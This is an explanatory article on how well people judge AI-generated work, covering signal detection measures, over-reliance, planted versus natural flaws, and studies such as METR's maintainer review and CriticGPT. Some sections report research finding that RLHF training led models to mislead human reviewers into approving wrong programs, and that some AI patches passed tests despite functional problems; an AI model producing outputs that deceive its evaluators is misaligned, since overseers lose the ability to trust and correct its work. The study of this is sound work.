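# How well people can judge AI-generated work: errors, design choices, and why evaluating an output is harder than prompting

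## What it means to judge AI-generated work

Judging AI-generated work means deciding whether to accept, correct or reject something an AI system has produced, such as a program, a data analysis, a report or a proof. The finished work is the artefact, and the person who decides is the reviewer, whether or not she also wrote the prompt. Researchers in psychology, human-computer interaction and machine learning have studied this decision, mostly under various other names, such as evaluation, oversight and reliance.

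An invented example gives an idea of how much the decision contains. The manager of a chain of gyms hands an AI system a spreadsheet of members and asks whether the reminder emails she began sending in March reduced cancellations. A minute later she has two pages and a chart. Monthly cancellations fell from 6.1% before March to 4.8% afterwards, and the headline is that the emails cut cancellations by about a fifth. Before she can accept this, she has to settle four things:

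- Are the facts right? She can check both percentages against the spreadsheet, and the fifth follows by division.
- Does the method fit the question? She asked about a cause. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the emails from the time of year, and if people who join in January tend to give up in February, the rate would have fallen anyway.
- Is anything missing? The chain cut its prices in April. The spreadsheet has no column for prices, so nothing on the two pages will remind her of it.
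- What did the system settle without asking? It counted members who had paused their membership as members who stayed, and it dropped 212 rows that had no joining date.

The manager can look up only the facts. Checking the method takes some statistics, and spotting the missing price cut takes knowledge of the business. The treatment of paused members is a structural choice, meaning a decision about approach, organisation or method that was left open in the prompt and fixed in the artefact. It might be an error, a mismatch with how this chain keeps its books, or a defensible choice. She has to notice that a choice was made before she can judge which it is.

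### The gulfs of execution and evaluation

The usual framework for this kind of problem comes from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's *Cognitive Engineering* (1986). Norman observed that people have goals in their own terms while machines have states in physical terms, so anyone using a machine has to translate in both directions. The gulf of execution is the gap between wanting something and getting the system to do it, and the gulf of evaluation is the gap between what the system did and knowing whether it was what one wanted. Norman credited the image of a gulf to his colleagues Jim Hollan and Ed Hutchins.

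He divided the round trip into seven stages. The user sets a goal. To cross the gulf of execution she forms an intention, works out a sequence of actions and carries it out. To cross back she perceives the state of the system, interprets it, and compares her interpretation with the goals and intentions she began with. (Norman called this an approximation. Real activity skips stages and repeats them.)

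Norman's own refrigerator was hard to set, and the results were hard to judge. It had two compartments and two dials, one labelled for the freezer and one for fresh food, but the dials interacted, so neither worked quite as labelled. The temperature then took 24 hours to settle, and by the time he could see a result, he had forgotten what he had done to get it. Norman concluded that delay makes evaluation harder because users forget the details of their own intentions. Anyone who leaves an AI system to work for an afternoon and comes back to a large artefact is in a similar position.

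Prompting belongs to the gulf of execution, and reviewing to the gulf of evaluation. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) works out this mapping in detail. It points out that users of older software invoke an operation, such as deleting a word, whereas users of an AI system describe an outcome and the system finds the operations. The paper also divides evaluation into verifying that the output does what the reviewer intended and understanding the output. A reviewer can fail at either one alone. Twelve referees spent four years on a machine-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, a claim about the densest way to pack spheres, and could not certify it. Go experts could see where the Go-playing program AlphaGo had put its stone on move 37 of a famous game, but they needed detailed analysis to understand that the move was excellent.

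Terry and colleagues add a third gap, the "process gulf", between how a person would reach a result and how the AI system reaches it. This gap mainly affects execution, since users may want to steer the process, but it also affects evaluation, since one way to check an answer is to look at the working. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) applies their scheme and concludes that a model whose correct answers users cannot verify has failed at evaluation, however high its truthfulness score.

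Prompting has its own difficulties. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the "gulf of envisioning", Subramonyam and colleagues' 2024 term for the gap between what a user intends and the prompt she writes. Terry and colleagues give the example "Write me a TODO app", which does not specify the programming language, platform or features. Such a request is underspecified, meaning that several materially different artefacts would satisfy it.

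Norman's scheme also fits less well when a request is underspecified, because its final stage compares the result with intentions the user already had. The gym manager had no intention about paused members, so she has nothing to compare that part of the result with and must decide how to treat them while she reviews the answer. A reviewer who did not write the prompt must also reconstruct the goals.

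### Measuring detection

Flaws are easier to study than choices because researchers can count them. Suppose every artefact is either flawed or sound, and a reviewer either flags or approves it. Flagging a flawed artefact is a hit, approving a flawed one is a miss, and flagging a sound one is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of flawed artefacts that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound artefacts that the reviewer flags.

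A hit rate on its own means little, since a reviewer who flags everything scores 100%. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements made on noisy evidence, deals with this by pulling apart skill and caution. Imagine that each artefact leaves the reviewer with some amount of suspicion. Sound artefacts produce a bell curve of suspicion, and flawed ones produce a second bell curve, of the same width, further to the right. Her sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two peaks in units of the curves' spread. Her threshold, or criterion, is the amount of suspicion she requires before she flags. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out the standard formulas, in which H is the hit rate, FA is the false-alarm rate and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve:

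d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

A criterion c of zero puts the threshold midway between the two peaks. A positive c means that the reviewer is slow to flag.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed this framework for people who oversee AI systems. It is useful in practice because it separates problems that would need different remedies. For example, an explanation attached to an AI output could do harm in two ways, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study with language models as overseers, states as rival hypotheses. An elaborate record of the AI's working might make the overseer less vigilant, which would lower d′, or it might offer more things to doubt, which would move the threshold and produce more rejections of correct work. A count of total mistakes could not distinguish the two.

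Some AI papers treat "approved as correct" as the positive answer, so they count a wrong output that a reviewer approves as a false positive, where signal detection theory calls it a miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that reviewers' false positive rate on wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9% after the researchers trained the model on a stand-in for human approval. The reviewers were approving more wrong programs, and their hit rate, the share of wrong programs they caught, fell from about 70% to about 52%. A reader who takes "false positive" to mean "false alarm" will wrongly conclude that the reviewers had grown too suspicious.

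### A worked example

Suppose a reviewer looks at 1,000 artefacts, of which 5% are flawed. She flags 60% of the flawed artefacts (her hit rate) and 10% of the sound ones (her false-alarm rate). She therefore catches 30 of the 50 flawed artefacts, misses 20, and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 sound ones. Of her 125 flags, 30 (24%) are right. Her d′ is z(0.60) − z(0.10), or 0.25 + 1.28, which is about 1.5. Her criterion is about 0.5, so she leans towards approval.

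Now a better model arrives and only 1% of the artefacts are flawed. The reviewer has not changed at all.

| | 5% flawed | 1% flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed artefacts | 50 | 10 |
| Hits | 30 | 6 |
| Misses | 20 | 4 |
| False alarms | 95 | 99 |
| Share of her flags that are right | 24% | 5.7% |
| Share of approved artefacts that are flawed | 2.3% | 0.4% |

With the old model, about one flag in four was worth raising. With the new one, it is about one in seventeen or eighteen, and each unnecessary flag makes someone recheck work that was fine. A better model can therefore make flagging feel less rewarding, even though the reviewer is as good at spotting errors as before.

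She might well respond by flagging less. If she raises her threshold until she catches only 3 of the 10 flawed artefacts, then with the same d′ her false alarms drop from 99 to about 20, which makes her work much more pleasant. She now misses seven flawed artefacts instead of four, though that is still fewer than the 20 she missed when the model was worse. Whether the increase matters depends on how much harm a single flaw can do, since a wrong drug dose is far more serious than a clumsy chart.

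Accuracy alone would not show any of this. At a flaw rate of 5%, she judges 885 of the 1,000 artefacts correctly, or 88.5%. A colleague who approves everything without reading it scores 95%, or 99% with the better model.

### Over-reliance

Over-reliance broadly means accepting or weighting an AI output more than its quality warrants. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this behaviour from trust, which is a state of mind. The two can diverge, as when someone short of time uses an output she does not much trust.

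Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that researchers still define and measure appropriate reliance in several ways. The common definition counts accepting incorrect advice as over-reliance and rejecting correct advice as under-reliance, which correspond to the misses and false alarms described above. By that definition, the colleague who approves everything over-relies on the 50 flawed artefacts and relies appropriately on the 950 sound ones. Raees and Papangelis argue that a user who accepts every suggestion from an accurate system may get good results but is only complying. For them, appropriate reliance requires the user to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. The colleague has no sensitivity because he treats flawed and sound work alike.

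Counting misses is also unfair to careful reviewers. Someone who checks everything but misses a subtle flaw is counted as over-reliant, just like someone who never looked. A high miss rate alone therefore doesn't show that people are lazy or credulous.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

To compute any of these rates, researchers need to know which artefacts are flawed. One solution is a planted-flaw experiment, in which they take work they believe to be sound, insert flaws of known kinds in known places, give it to reviewers and count how many of the flaws the reviewers find.

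*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) does this with real scientific papers, using 177 errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers, sorted by type and severity. The reviewers were AI systems, but the method is the same for people, and it gives detail that would be hard to get otherwise. One system, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, found 53% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers but only 9% of the citation errors. Almost every system did better as the errors went from subtle to blatant, so any single hit rate calls for caution, because planting obvious errors inflates it.

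The answer key is also incomplete. Real papers and programs contain flaws that nobody planted, and when a reviewer finds one, the experimenter may score it as a false alarm. Experimenters also have a strong incentive to make flaws far more common than they are in ordinary use, because collecting 50 flawed artefacts at a realistic rate of 1% would require 5,000 artefacts and people willing to read them.

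The deeper worry is that planted flaws may not resemble the flaws that arise on their own. Wen and colleagues have some evidence for this, although it concerns an automatic detector, not human reviewers. Earlier researchers had found that a detector that looks for signs of trouble in a model's internal activity was nearly perfect at spotting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on flaws that had arisen in ordinary training, it did little better than chance.

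Their human reviewers also worked on naturally occurring flaws. This was possible because the tasks came with an answer key. Each programming problem had 34 automatic tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all. Most work that people want from AI systems has no answer key.

Without one, researchers can still ask experts to judge the reviews. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated criticisms of real papers from the Nature family of journals. They judged 92.3% of the top-rated human reviewer's criticisms to be correct. The AI reviewers scored six to ten percentage points lower, though the issues they raised were more significant. This method tests reviewers on realistic flaws in realistic work, but it only measures the share of criticisms that hold up, which corresponds to the 24% in the worked example rather than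 the 60%. Since nobody has a complete list of what was wrong with the papers, nobody can tell how much every reviewer missed.

For studying errors, it makes sense to use both planted flaws, which have known answers, and natural flaws, which are more realistic. Neither method works for structural choices, because both require the item to be definitely right or wrong. For example, a researcher cannot plant "counted paused members as retained" as a flaw, because it is the right choice for many gyms, and no set of tests will fail it. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly criticize measures of reliance for assuming that an answer is either right or wrong and that somebody knows which. Langer and colleagues had a similar problem with unfair outputs and concluded that a standard of fairness has to be chosen before detections can be counted. For structural choices, the standard would have to come from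 each user's purposes, which the user may not have worked out.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much users edit an AI draft before they use it. That could be informative for factual slips. For structural choices, it can't distinguish a manager who considered the paused members and agreed with the system from one who never knew the question existed, because neither would change the draft.

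## Errors, mismatches with context, and defensible choices

The gym manager could object that a percentage in her report on the emails is wrong, that the report would suit another gym but not hers, or that she would have done the analysis differently. Each objection needs different evidence and a different response, so it helps to know which one she is making.

An error is a feature of the output that is wrong by every standard that could reasonably apply. A context mismatch is a feature that satisfies the task as stated but is wrong for the user's circumstances. A defensible alternative is a choice that a competent person could justify and the user could accept, though the reviewer might have chosen differently. These labels apply to individual features because one report can easily contain all three.

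| | Test | What the reviewer needs to know | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Would this be wrong for anyone who made this request? | The subject | Correct it |
| Context mismatch | Is it right for the request but wrong for this user? | The user's circumstances | Supply the missing facts and redo the work |
| Defensible alternative | Is it merely not what I would have done? | The other options, and what each would cost | Leave it, or change it if that is cheap |

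The order of the tests matters. A reviewer who starts with "not what I would have done" can't tell errors from preferences, because that is true of almost every error too. She should first ask whether anyone could defend the feature, then whether it is acceptable for this user, and call it a preference only if the answer to both is yes. For example, the AI system counted paused members as members who stayed. That choice is a mismatch if the chain records paused memberships as lost income, but it is fine if the manager only wants to know who has left for good.

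### The aquarium tickets

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher planning a school trip. She asks an AI agent, a system that can browse websites and make purchases on its own, what aquarium tickets cost for six adults and 50 children aged seven to nine. She gives the ages because she expects a youth price. After looking through the agent's steps, she confirms that the price matches the website and fits her budget, and tells the agent to buy the tickets. At the aquarium she owes a surcharge because the agent had wrongly priced all the children as state residents.

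Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call such a price task-valid, because it is correct under the constraints the teacher stated, but not user-valid, because it is wrong for her. They treat user-valid answers as a subset of task-valid ones, so an error is neither task-valid nor user-valid, a context mismatch is only task-valid, and a defensible alternative is both.

The teacher reviewed the agent's work carefully and would have caught a misread price or an arithmetic error. But the website did offer that price, so comparing the agent's figure with the site could not reveal the problem. Asking the agent to check again would probably have produced the same figure. She needed to tell it where the children lived, and nothing had prompted her to think of that. According to the paper, better agents will not remove this difficulty, because an agent that always finds a task-valid answer can still find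 one that does not meet the user's needs.

Pricing the children as residents was a mismatch, and the agent arguably also made an error by leaving that assumption out of its answer. If the aquarium charges by residency, a competent human assistant would have mentioned it, whatever price she quoted.

The scheme also works poorly when the request is mistaken. If the teacher had miscounted her class and asked for a price for 50 children, that price would match her request but be wrong for the trip, and the price she needed would not be task-valid. The independent researcher Christo Zietsman (2026) calls the equivalent in software a specification defect, where the requirements are consistent and the program meets them but still does not do what its users need.

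### Conventions that the code does not mention

A customer pays $1,200 for a year's insurance and cancels after 100 days. If the insurer charges her for 100 days out of 365, she owes $328.77. In a leap year, 100 days out of the actual 366 comes to $327.87. If the policy promises to count actual days, a program that always divides by 365 will charge the wrong amount in a leap year, even though it contains no logical error. Someone who knows nothing about insurance might well think the choice of divisor is a matter of taste.

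Whether the fixed divisor is an error or a mismatch with context depends on how general that promise is. If every insurer who could have made the request has to count actual days, it is an error. If some of them may use a fixed 365-day year (finance has such rules), it is a mismatch for those who have to count actual days. Reading the program more closely will not settle the question, because the answer depends on how insurers have to count days.

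Zietsman included this case in a small experiment on whether AI reviewers notice flaws of this kind. He took five Python functions, each with one planted bug that was wrong only under the conventions of some trade, and had Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, review each function five times without a specification. In a first run, the descriptions inside the code stated the conventions, so Claude could simply compare the two. Zietsman replaced them with neutral descriptions and ran the reviews again, with these results:

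| Function | What the code did | What the convention requires | Reviews that caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance premium | Divided by a fixed 365 days | Actual days | 5 of 5 |
| Income tax | Applied one flat rate | A separate rate for each bracket | 5 of 5 |
| Aircraft maintenance | Waited until flying hours and flight cycles both passed their limits | Either limit is enough | 5 of 5 |
| Employee share pool | Used the company's value after new investment | The value before it | 4 of 5 |
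| Interest rates between two dates | Interpolated in a straight line | Log-linear interpolation | 0 of 5 |

Detection ranged from 0% to 100%. The insurance bug was easy to catch because programmers commonly treat a 365 typed directly into code as a warning sign. The interest-rate function had clean code and sound logic, so only someone who knew the bond market's convention could see that it was wrong.

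Another experiment tested four AI reviewers on five new functions. One function broke the medical coding rule that a code for the external cause of an injury cannot serve as the principal diagnosis. The reviewers missed this error in all 20 reviews. A second function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Google's Gemini caught the swap in all five of its reviews, but all five of Claude's reviews described the swapped figures as the official ones.

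Zietsman also ran executable specifications, which are tests that define the required behaviour in advance, and these caught every bug. This was expected, since he wrote the bugs himself and aimed the tests at them. He describes his results as directional, and ten functions are too few to support a stronger claim. The reviewers were also AI systems, so the results don't measure how often people would miss the same bugs.

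The experiments help separate the kind of flaw from how hard it is to notice. The medical coding rule appears in published guidelines that apply to everyone who uses those codes, so breaking it is an error even though all 20 reviews missed it. Zietsman also mentions a case that no public experiment could test, where the rule exists only in one company's unpublished policy. An outsider could not have known about that rule, and code that breaks it is a context mismatch, even if the consequences for the company are just as bad.

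### Missing limitations

Omissions are hard to classify because the reviewer can't point to a wrong sentence. Suppose the gym report gave both cancellation rates correctly but never mentioned the time of year. Whether that was an error depends on how the report described the fall. "Cancellations fell after the emails began" is true as it stands, and a manager who knows about her January joiners can allow for the time of year herself. "The emails cut cancellations by a fifth" needs the caveat, because the comparison can't support that claim for any gym. Leaving out the April price cut is a mismatch with context, since neither the prompt nor the spreadsheet mentioned prices, although a good report would have warned that other changes in the spring might explain the fall.

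A reviewer can classify an omission by imagining the report with the missing sentence added. If any sensible reader would then draw a different conclusion, the omission is an error. If only this user would, because of her particular situation, it is a mismatch with context. If nobody would, it is a defensible choice, and the reviewer just prefers a longer report.

For a study of how people read AI-generated data analyses, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues chose two datasets on which defensible methods gave results ranging from negative to positive. Presenting one result as the answer, without mentioning that another defensible method reverses it, would be an error by the test above.

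### Sound designs that will be costly to change

Suppose an AI system builds a booking service as a dozen small programs that pass messages to one another, but the reviewer would have written a single program. The service works, but switching to the reviewer's design later would mean rewriting most of it.

If the people who will maintain a design are unfamiliar with it, that is evidence against it because they are part of the user's circumstances, but the reviewer's own unfamiliarity is not. Google's book on software engineering lists questions that the owners of a part of its code tend to ask about a proposed change, including whether their team has the expertise to maintain it.

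A poorly structured program takes longer to change, even if it behaves perfectly. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, cite two experiments that compared pairs of systems with the same functions but different structures. In one, adding new functions took 28% longer in the worse-structured system and fixing errors took 36% longer. In the other, changes to requirements took 36% longer and fixing errors 28% longer. They also point out that looking for structural problems makes very little sense if nobody will modify the software after the review. The dozen small programs might therefore be a defensible alternative for a service that will run for one weekend festival, but a mismatch for one that a two-person team must maintain for ten years. If the festival's organisers later decide to keep the service, the same design becomes a mismatch.

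Some structural mismatches depend on intentions that nobody wrote down. Zietsman gives the example of a half-finished migration, in which some parts of a program follow a new design and others still follow the old one. An AI system may extend the old design and produce code that passes every test, and only someone who knows that the team is abandoning that design can tell that the code is wrong.

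### How working reviewers treat preferences

Programmers faced this problem long before AI systems wrote code. Under Google's *Code Review Developer Guide*, reviewers should accept an author's preference if the author can show, using data or engineering principles, that several approaches are equally valid. The company's style guide settles questions of style, and anything it doesn't cover is personal preference unless the existing code already follows a pattern. Reviewers may still raise such points, but they start the comment with "Nit:" to show that the author can ignore it.

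Google is less tolerant of differences in design, which it says are almost never just a matter of taste. The author has to demonstrate that the options are equally good before the reviewer gives way. When the author is an AI system, the reviewer has to ask for that demonstration and judge it herself.

Google also divides approval into separate roles, although one person often fills them all. Another engineer confirms that the code is correct and understandable. An owner of that part of the codebase confirms that the change is appropriate there, and someone with a company qualification in the programming language confirms that it follows the agreed conventions. The owner is best placed to catch mismatches. She can refuse a well-designed feature because she does not want it in her system, even if the programmer made no error.

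Mäntylä and Lassenius studied nine code reviews at a software company and 23 by students, which produced 388 and 371 findings. About three-quarters of the findings concerned problems that did not affect what the program visibly did, but affected its evolvability, the paper's term for how easily people can understand and modify the code. Defects that might make the program fail when it ran accounted for about 20% of the findings at the company and 13% among the students. The rest were false positives. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* reports a similar 75:25 split between maintainability and function among more than 1,400 changes to reviewed code in two projects.

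The 75% includes more than matters of preference, because Mäntylä and Lassenius counted anything the review team agreed was a departure from quality, from uninformative names and missing blank lines to much more serious problems. At the company, 55% of the evolvability defects concerned structure, and some of these required the programmer to rethink her solution. The programmers had also tested their code lightly before the reviews, which would have removed some of the malfunctions.

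Translators who correct machine output make a similar distinction. They call it a "preferential edit" when a translator rewrites an accurate, acceptable sentence because she would have phrased it differently. Guidelines for this work commonly ask translators to keep as much of the machine's text as they can, since a client who is paying for corrections does not want to pay for a fresh translation. Replacing "customer" with "client" is usually a preferential edit, but if the client's glossary requires "client", the machine's version was a mismatch with the context.

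### Whether maintainers would accept AI-written code

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) provides some of the best evidence on how these objections arise in AI-generated work. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program, and merging it means accepting it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, took its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. The benchmark uses automatic tests to determine whether an AI system's code has resolved each issue.

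Four active maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models as if deciding whether to merge them. They were not told whether a person or an AI system had written each patch, though they may sometimes have guessed. The patches in the main analysis had already passed automated tests. After adjusting for inconsistency among the maintainers, METR still found that they would have rejected roughly half of these patches.

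METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore scored the AI models relative to 68%, so a model would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its patches.

On average, the maintainers judged the human patches to be about 90% of the way to being mergeable, and METR infers that some subjectivity enters at the last stage. Some refusals may have other causes, because the issues were old and the maintainers had to work without their usual automatic checks.

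METR tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as acceptable if a maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models' scores were still only about half their scores on the tests, which suggests that fussiness wasn't the only reason maintainers refused AI patches.

The maintainers also recorded a main reason for each refusal. The patch might fail to resolve the issue or have bugs of its own, it might break other code, or its quality might be poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. Almost anyone would count the first two as errors. METR's "code quality" category is more mixed, because it covers both violations of a project's written standards, which apply to every contributor, and complaints that may only be one maintainer's preference, such as a dislike of long functions.

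The technology news site The Decoder interpreted the results as showing that many patches were rejected for functional errors rather than style. The reasons for rejection varied by model. METR reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more patches accepted than its predecessor, but also more that passed the tests despite functional problems. With Claude 4 Opus, acceptance barely rose, but many patches that would previously have failed the tests were now faulted only for poor code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

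These results have several limits. The models had one attempt at each issue and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise her work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could probably fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, and later models may do better. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the problems during training. Contamination matters more for claims about what the models can do than for METR's comparison of test results with maintainers' judgments of the same patches.

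### Excusing errors and rejecting sound work

A reviewer who is keen not to be fussy may excuse an error as style. This could happen with the aircraft maintenance function in Zietsman's experiment. If the function waits for both limits to be passed, an aircraft that has passed its limit on flying hours but not on flight cycles will miss maintenance that is due. Yet a reviewer could see the choice between "and" and "or" as a small design decision, and defend "and" because it avoids unnecessary inspections. In signal detection terms this would be a miss, and the people who rely on the artefact would be affected, perhaps long after the reviewer approved it.

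Mismatches are easy to excuse in the same way. "That's just how the system set it out" is reasonable when said about a chart's colours, but a poor excuse when said about paused members.

The opposite mistake is a false alarm, in which a reviewer rejects a sound design as an error. Replacing something that worked takes time, and the replacement may contain errors that the original did not. Google warns that programmers lose the incentive to make improvements if reviewers make it very difficult to get any change accepted. An AI system won't lose motivation this way, but the person using it can still waste an afternoon making it imitate her own habits, and she may never find out that its method was better.

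Automatic checks can also reject defensible choices. OpenAI points out that tests in open-source projects can fail a different but equally good solution, because people wrote the tests to validate one particular change. METR's maintainers looked at rejected patches for 27 issues and found this problem in only one, although METR had not chosen those patches at random.

A reviewer can also make both mistakes at once. In all five reviews of Zietsman's interest-rate function, Claude questioned whether the inputs were in the right order, which was not the planted flaw, and then declared the flawed implementation correct.

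How long a reviewer spends on a doubtful case should depend partly on when they find it. Google asks its reviewers to send any major objection to a design immediately, even before they have read the rest of the change, because the programmer may already be building on it. A doubtful architecture will probably take more work to change next month than it would now, while a doubtful choice of wording will take about the same.

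### The objection that every standard is a preference

A sceptic could say that these categories only rank people's preferences. People made the rules that insurers should count actual days and that only certain codes can serve as a principal diagnosis. Mäntylä and Lassenius counted as a defect whatever the review team agreed was one, and METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the patches that their own projects had accepted. Google's *Style Guides and Rules* says that for programming rules, "good versus bad is subjective, and tailored to needs".

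Standards differ in how widely they bind. Arithmetic binds everyone, a medical coding rule binds everyone who uses those codes, and Google's style guide binds only Google's programmers. A reviewer's preference for short functions binds nobody. An error breaks a standard that would bind anyone who made the request. A context mismatch breaks a standard that binds this user, or fails to meet a need that she has and others might not. A defensible alternative conflicts only with the reviewer's taste.

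How widely a standard applies doesn't depend on how many people believe in it. Three of Zietsman's four AI reviewers missed the swapped fuel reserves. If a hundred more had missed them too, a pilot who relied on the program would still have taken off in a piston aircraft with 15 minutes less reserve fuel than the rules require.

This reply leaves some hard cases. The definitions depend on the words "reasonably" and "competent", and experts disagree about what those words cover. A statistician may think no competent analyst would answer a question about causes with a before-and-after comparison, while a manager who has to decide by Friday may think it good enough if it comes with a warning. Standards also change. METR notes that open-source projects may change what they accept as AI agents write and review more of their code. A reviewer who is unsure can at least try to name the standard she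 is applying and who has to follow it. If she can't name a standard the user has to follow or a need the user has, she should treat her objection as a preference.

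## How often people catch errors in AI output

People miss many errors in each other's work, so a low detection rate for AI output does not by itself show that AI errors are unusually hard to see. In 1978, the computer scientist Glenford Myers asked 59 experienced professionals to look for errors in a small program that had 15 known ones. On average they found about a third, though individual results varied greatly. The best methods had two people search separately and then pool their findings.

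Spreadsheets are closer to what the gym manager works with. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Raymond Panko, an information systems researcher, had sixty students search a spreadsheet for eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. He took steps to stop them from rushing. They found 63% of the errors alone and 83% in groups. The whole improvement came from combining what members had already found, since the group meetings turned up no new errors and one group lost an error that a member had found alone.

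Members of a group tended to miss the same errors. Each person missed 37% of the errors, so if the misses had been independent, a group's three pooled lists should have covered about 95% of them (1 − 0.37³). Panko also found that people who inspected alone were overconfident.

In 2022 OpenAI ran a similar test with prose. People wrote summaries with important but subtle flaws, and other people evaluated the summaries. The evaluators spotted the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with critiques written by an AI model. OpenAI pointed out that summarising isn't difficult for people, so a lack of expertise probably doesn't explain why the unaided evaluators missed so many flaws.

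### Inserted bugs in ChatGPT's code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested reviewers on code. The reviewers were contractors from the pool that OpenAI used for training ChatGPT, and they reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example, longer than in most experiments of this kind.

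Contractors prepared the main test by inserting a subtle bug into Python code that ChatGPT had written, then describing the bug as if they had found it in a review. In the paper's example, a function is supposed to make a list of several separate empty lists. After a small edit, every entry points to the same list, so changing one changes them all. The code still runs, and the bug isn't apparent until somebody uses the result.

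A second contractor then reviewed the altered code and wrote a critique, as did ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained to criticise code. Other contractors, who did not know who or what had written each critique, judged whether it mentioned the inserted bug. Both models caught many more bugs than the contractors who reviewed the code. The paper shows the catch rates in a bar chart without printing the percentages.

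The selection of bugs probably did not favour the models. The researchers asked the contractors who inserted bugs to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. They did not enforce this strictly, but it still made the bugs harder for AI critics to find. McAleese and colleagues accept that some people could surely outperform the models. The contractors were a representative sample of the people who did this work for OpenAI, and the researchers don't claim that they were the best reviewers available.

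The paper gives three reasons for the gap, in order of importance. The contractors wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments, they sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge (of a particular Python library, for example), and some bugs were hard to spot.

The first reason makes the comparison less clear. Critiques with more claims were more likely to mention the inserted bug, but longer critiques also contained more nitpicks and more problems that did not exist. People raised far fewer nitpicks and nonexistent problems than either model did. Some of the models' advantage may therefore have come from a lower threshold for reporting a problem.

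The inserted bugs were also more severe and harder to catch than the natural bugs in the study's other test set. The natural bugs were easier because that set included only bugs a contractor had already noticed. On the natural bugs, judges preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones in 63% of comparisons.

McAleese and colleagues also looked for naturally occurring errors that people had overlooked. They ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. Whenever CriticGPT flagged a possible problem, a contractor looked at the answer again with the critique beside it. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they lowered the rating by a similar amount only 6% of the time.

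These two percentages cover different sets of answers, because the 24% includes only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so we can't use them to work out what share of all errors people had missed. They do show that a perfect rating from one paid reviewer was weak evidence that an answer had no serious problems, and that a second unaided look often failed to reveal such problems.

#### People working with CriticGPT

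Some contractors started with a critique that CriticGPT had written, which they could edit, cut or add to. Their reviews covered serious problems more completely than those of contractors who worked alone, but no more completely than CriticGPT's own. Their reviews also had fewer nitpicks and invented problems than CriticGPT's, though more than those of the contractors who worked alone.

Contractors working with CriticGPT often deleted its comments or left them unchanged, and more rarely added their own. On the natural bugs, judges preferred these teams' critiques to those of unaided contractors in 60.4% of comparisons, and preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to the unaided contractors' in 62.8%. The error ranges overlap, so judges had no clear preference for teams over the model alone.

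In a separate experiment with harder problems, critiques from an early model made no significant difference to how accurately contractors judged code. The contractors saw two solutions to a competitive programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. Their accuracy fell as the problems got harder. The researchers had needed many attempts from ChatGPT to get any correct solutions, and they suspect that a single critique used too little computation to find the errors in the failed ones.

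Most of the code in the main study was short, and none of the tasks required a reviewer to move between files. The study did not cover bugs that spread across many lines. When OpenAI later described a newer code reviewer, it wrote that work like CriticGPT had been designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment.

### Training that makes errors harder to see

The contractors spent 50 minutes with each example, and ChatGPT's bugs were not deliberately hidden. Wen and colleagues, whose results on programs appeared earlier, studied what happens when training rewards a model for whatever people approve.

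The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training then adjusts the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. If confident quotations impress raters, the second model will probably learn to score them highly, and the first will learn to produce them whether or not they are accurate.

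Wen and colleagues tested this on reading questions as well as programs. For the reading task, they hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Participants saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and the researchers paid twice as much for correct decisions. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could write tests and run the code.

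The reading experiment used two versions of RLHF. One used ratings of arguments about this kind of question, and the other used general preferences from users of a public chatbot website. For programs, the researchers used an automatic substitute for human ratings.

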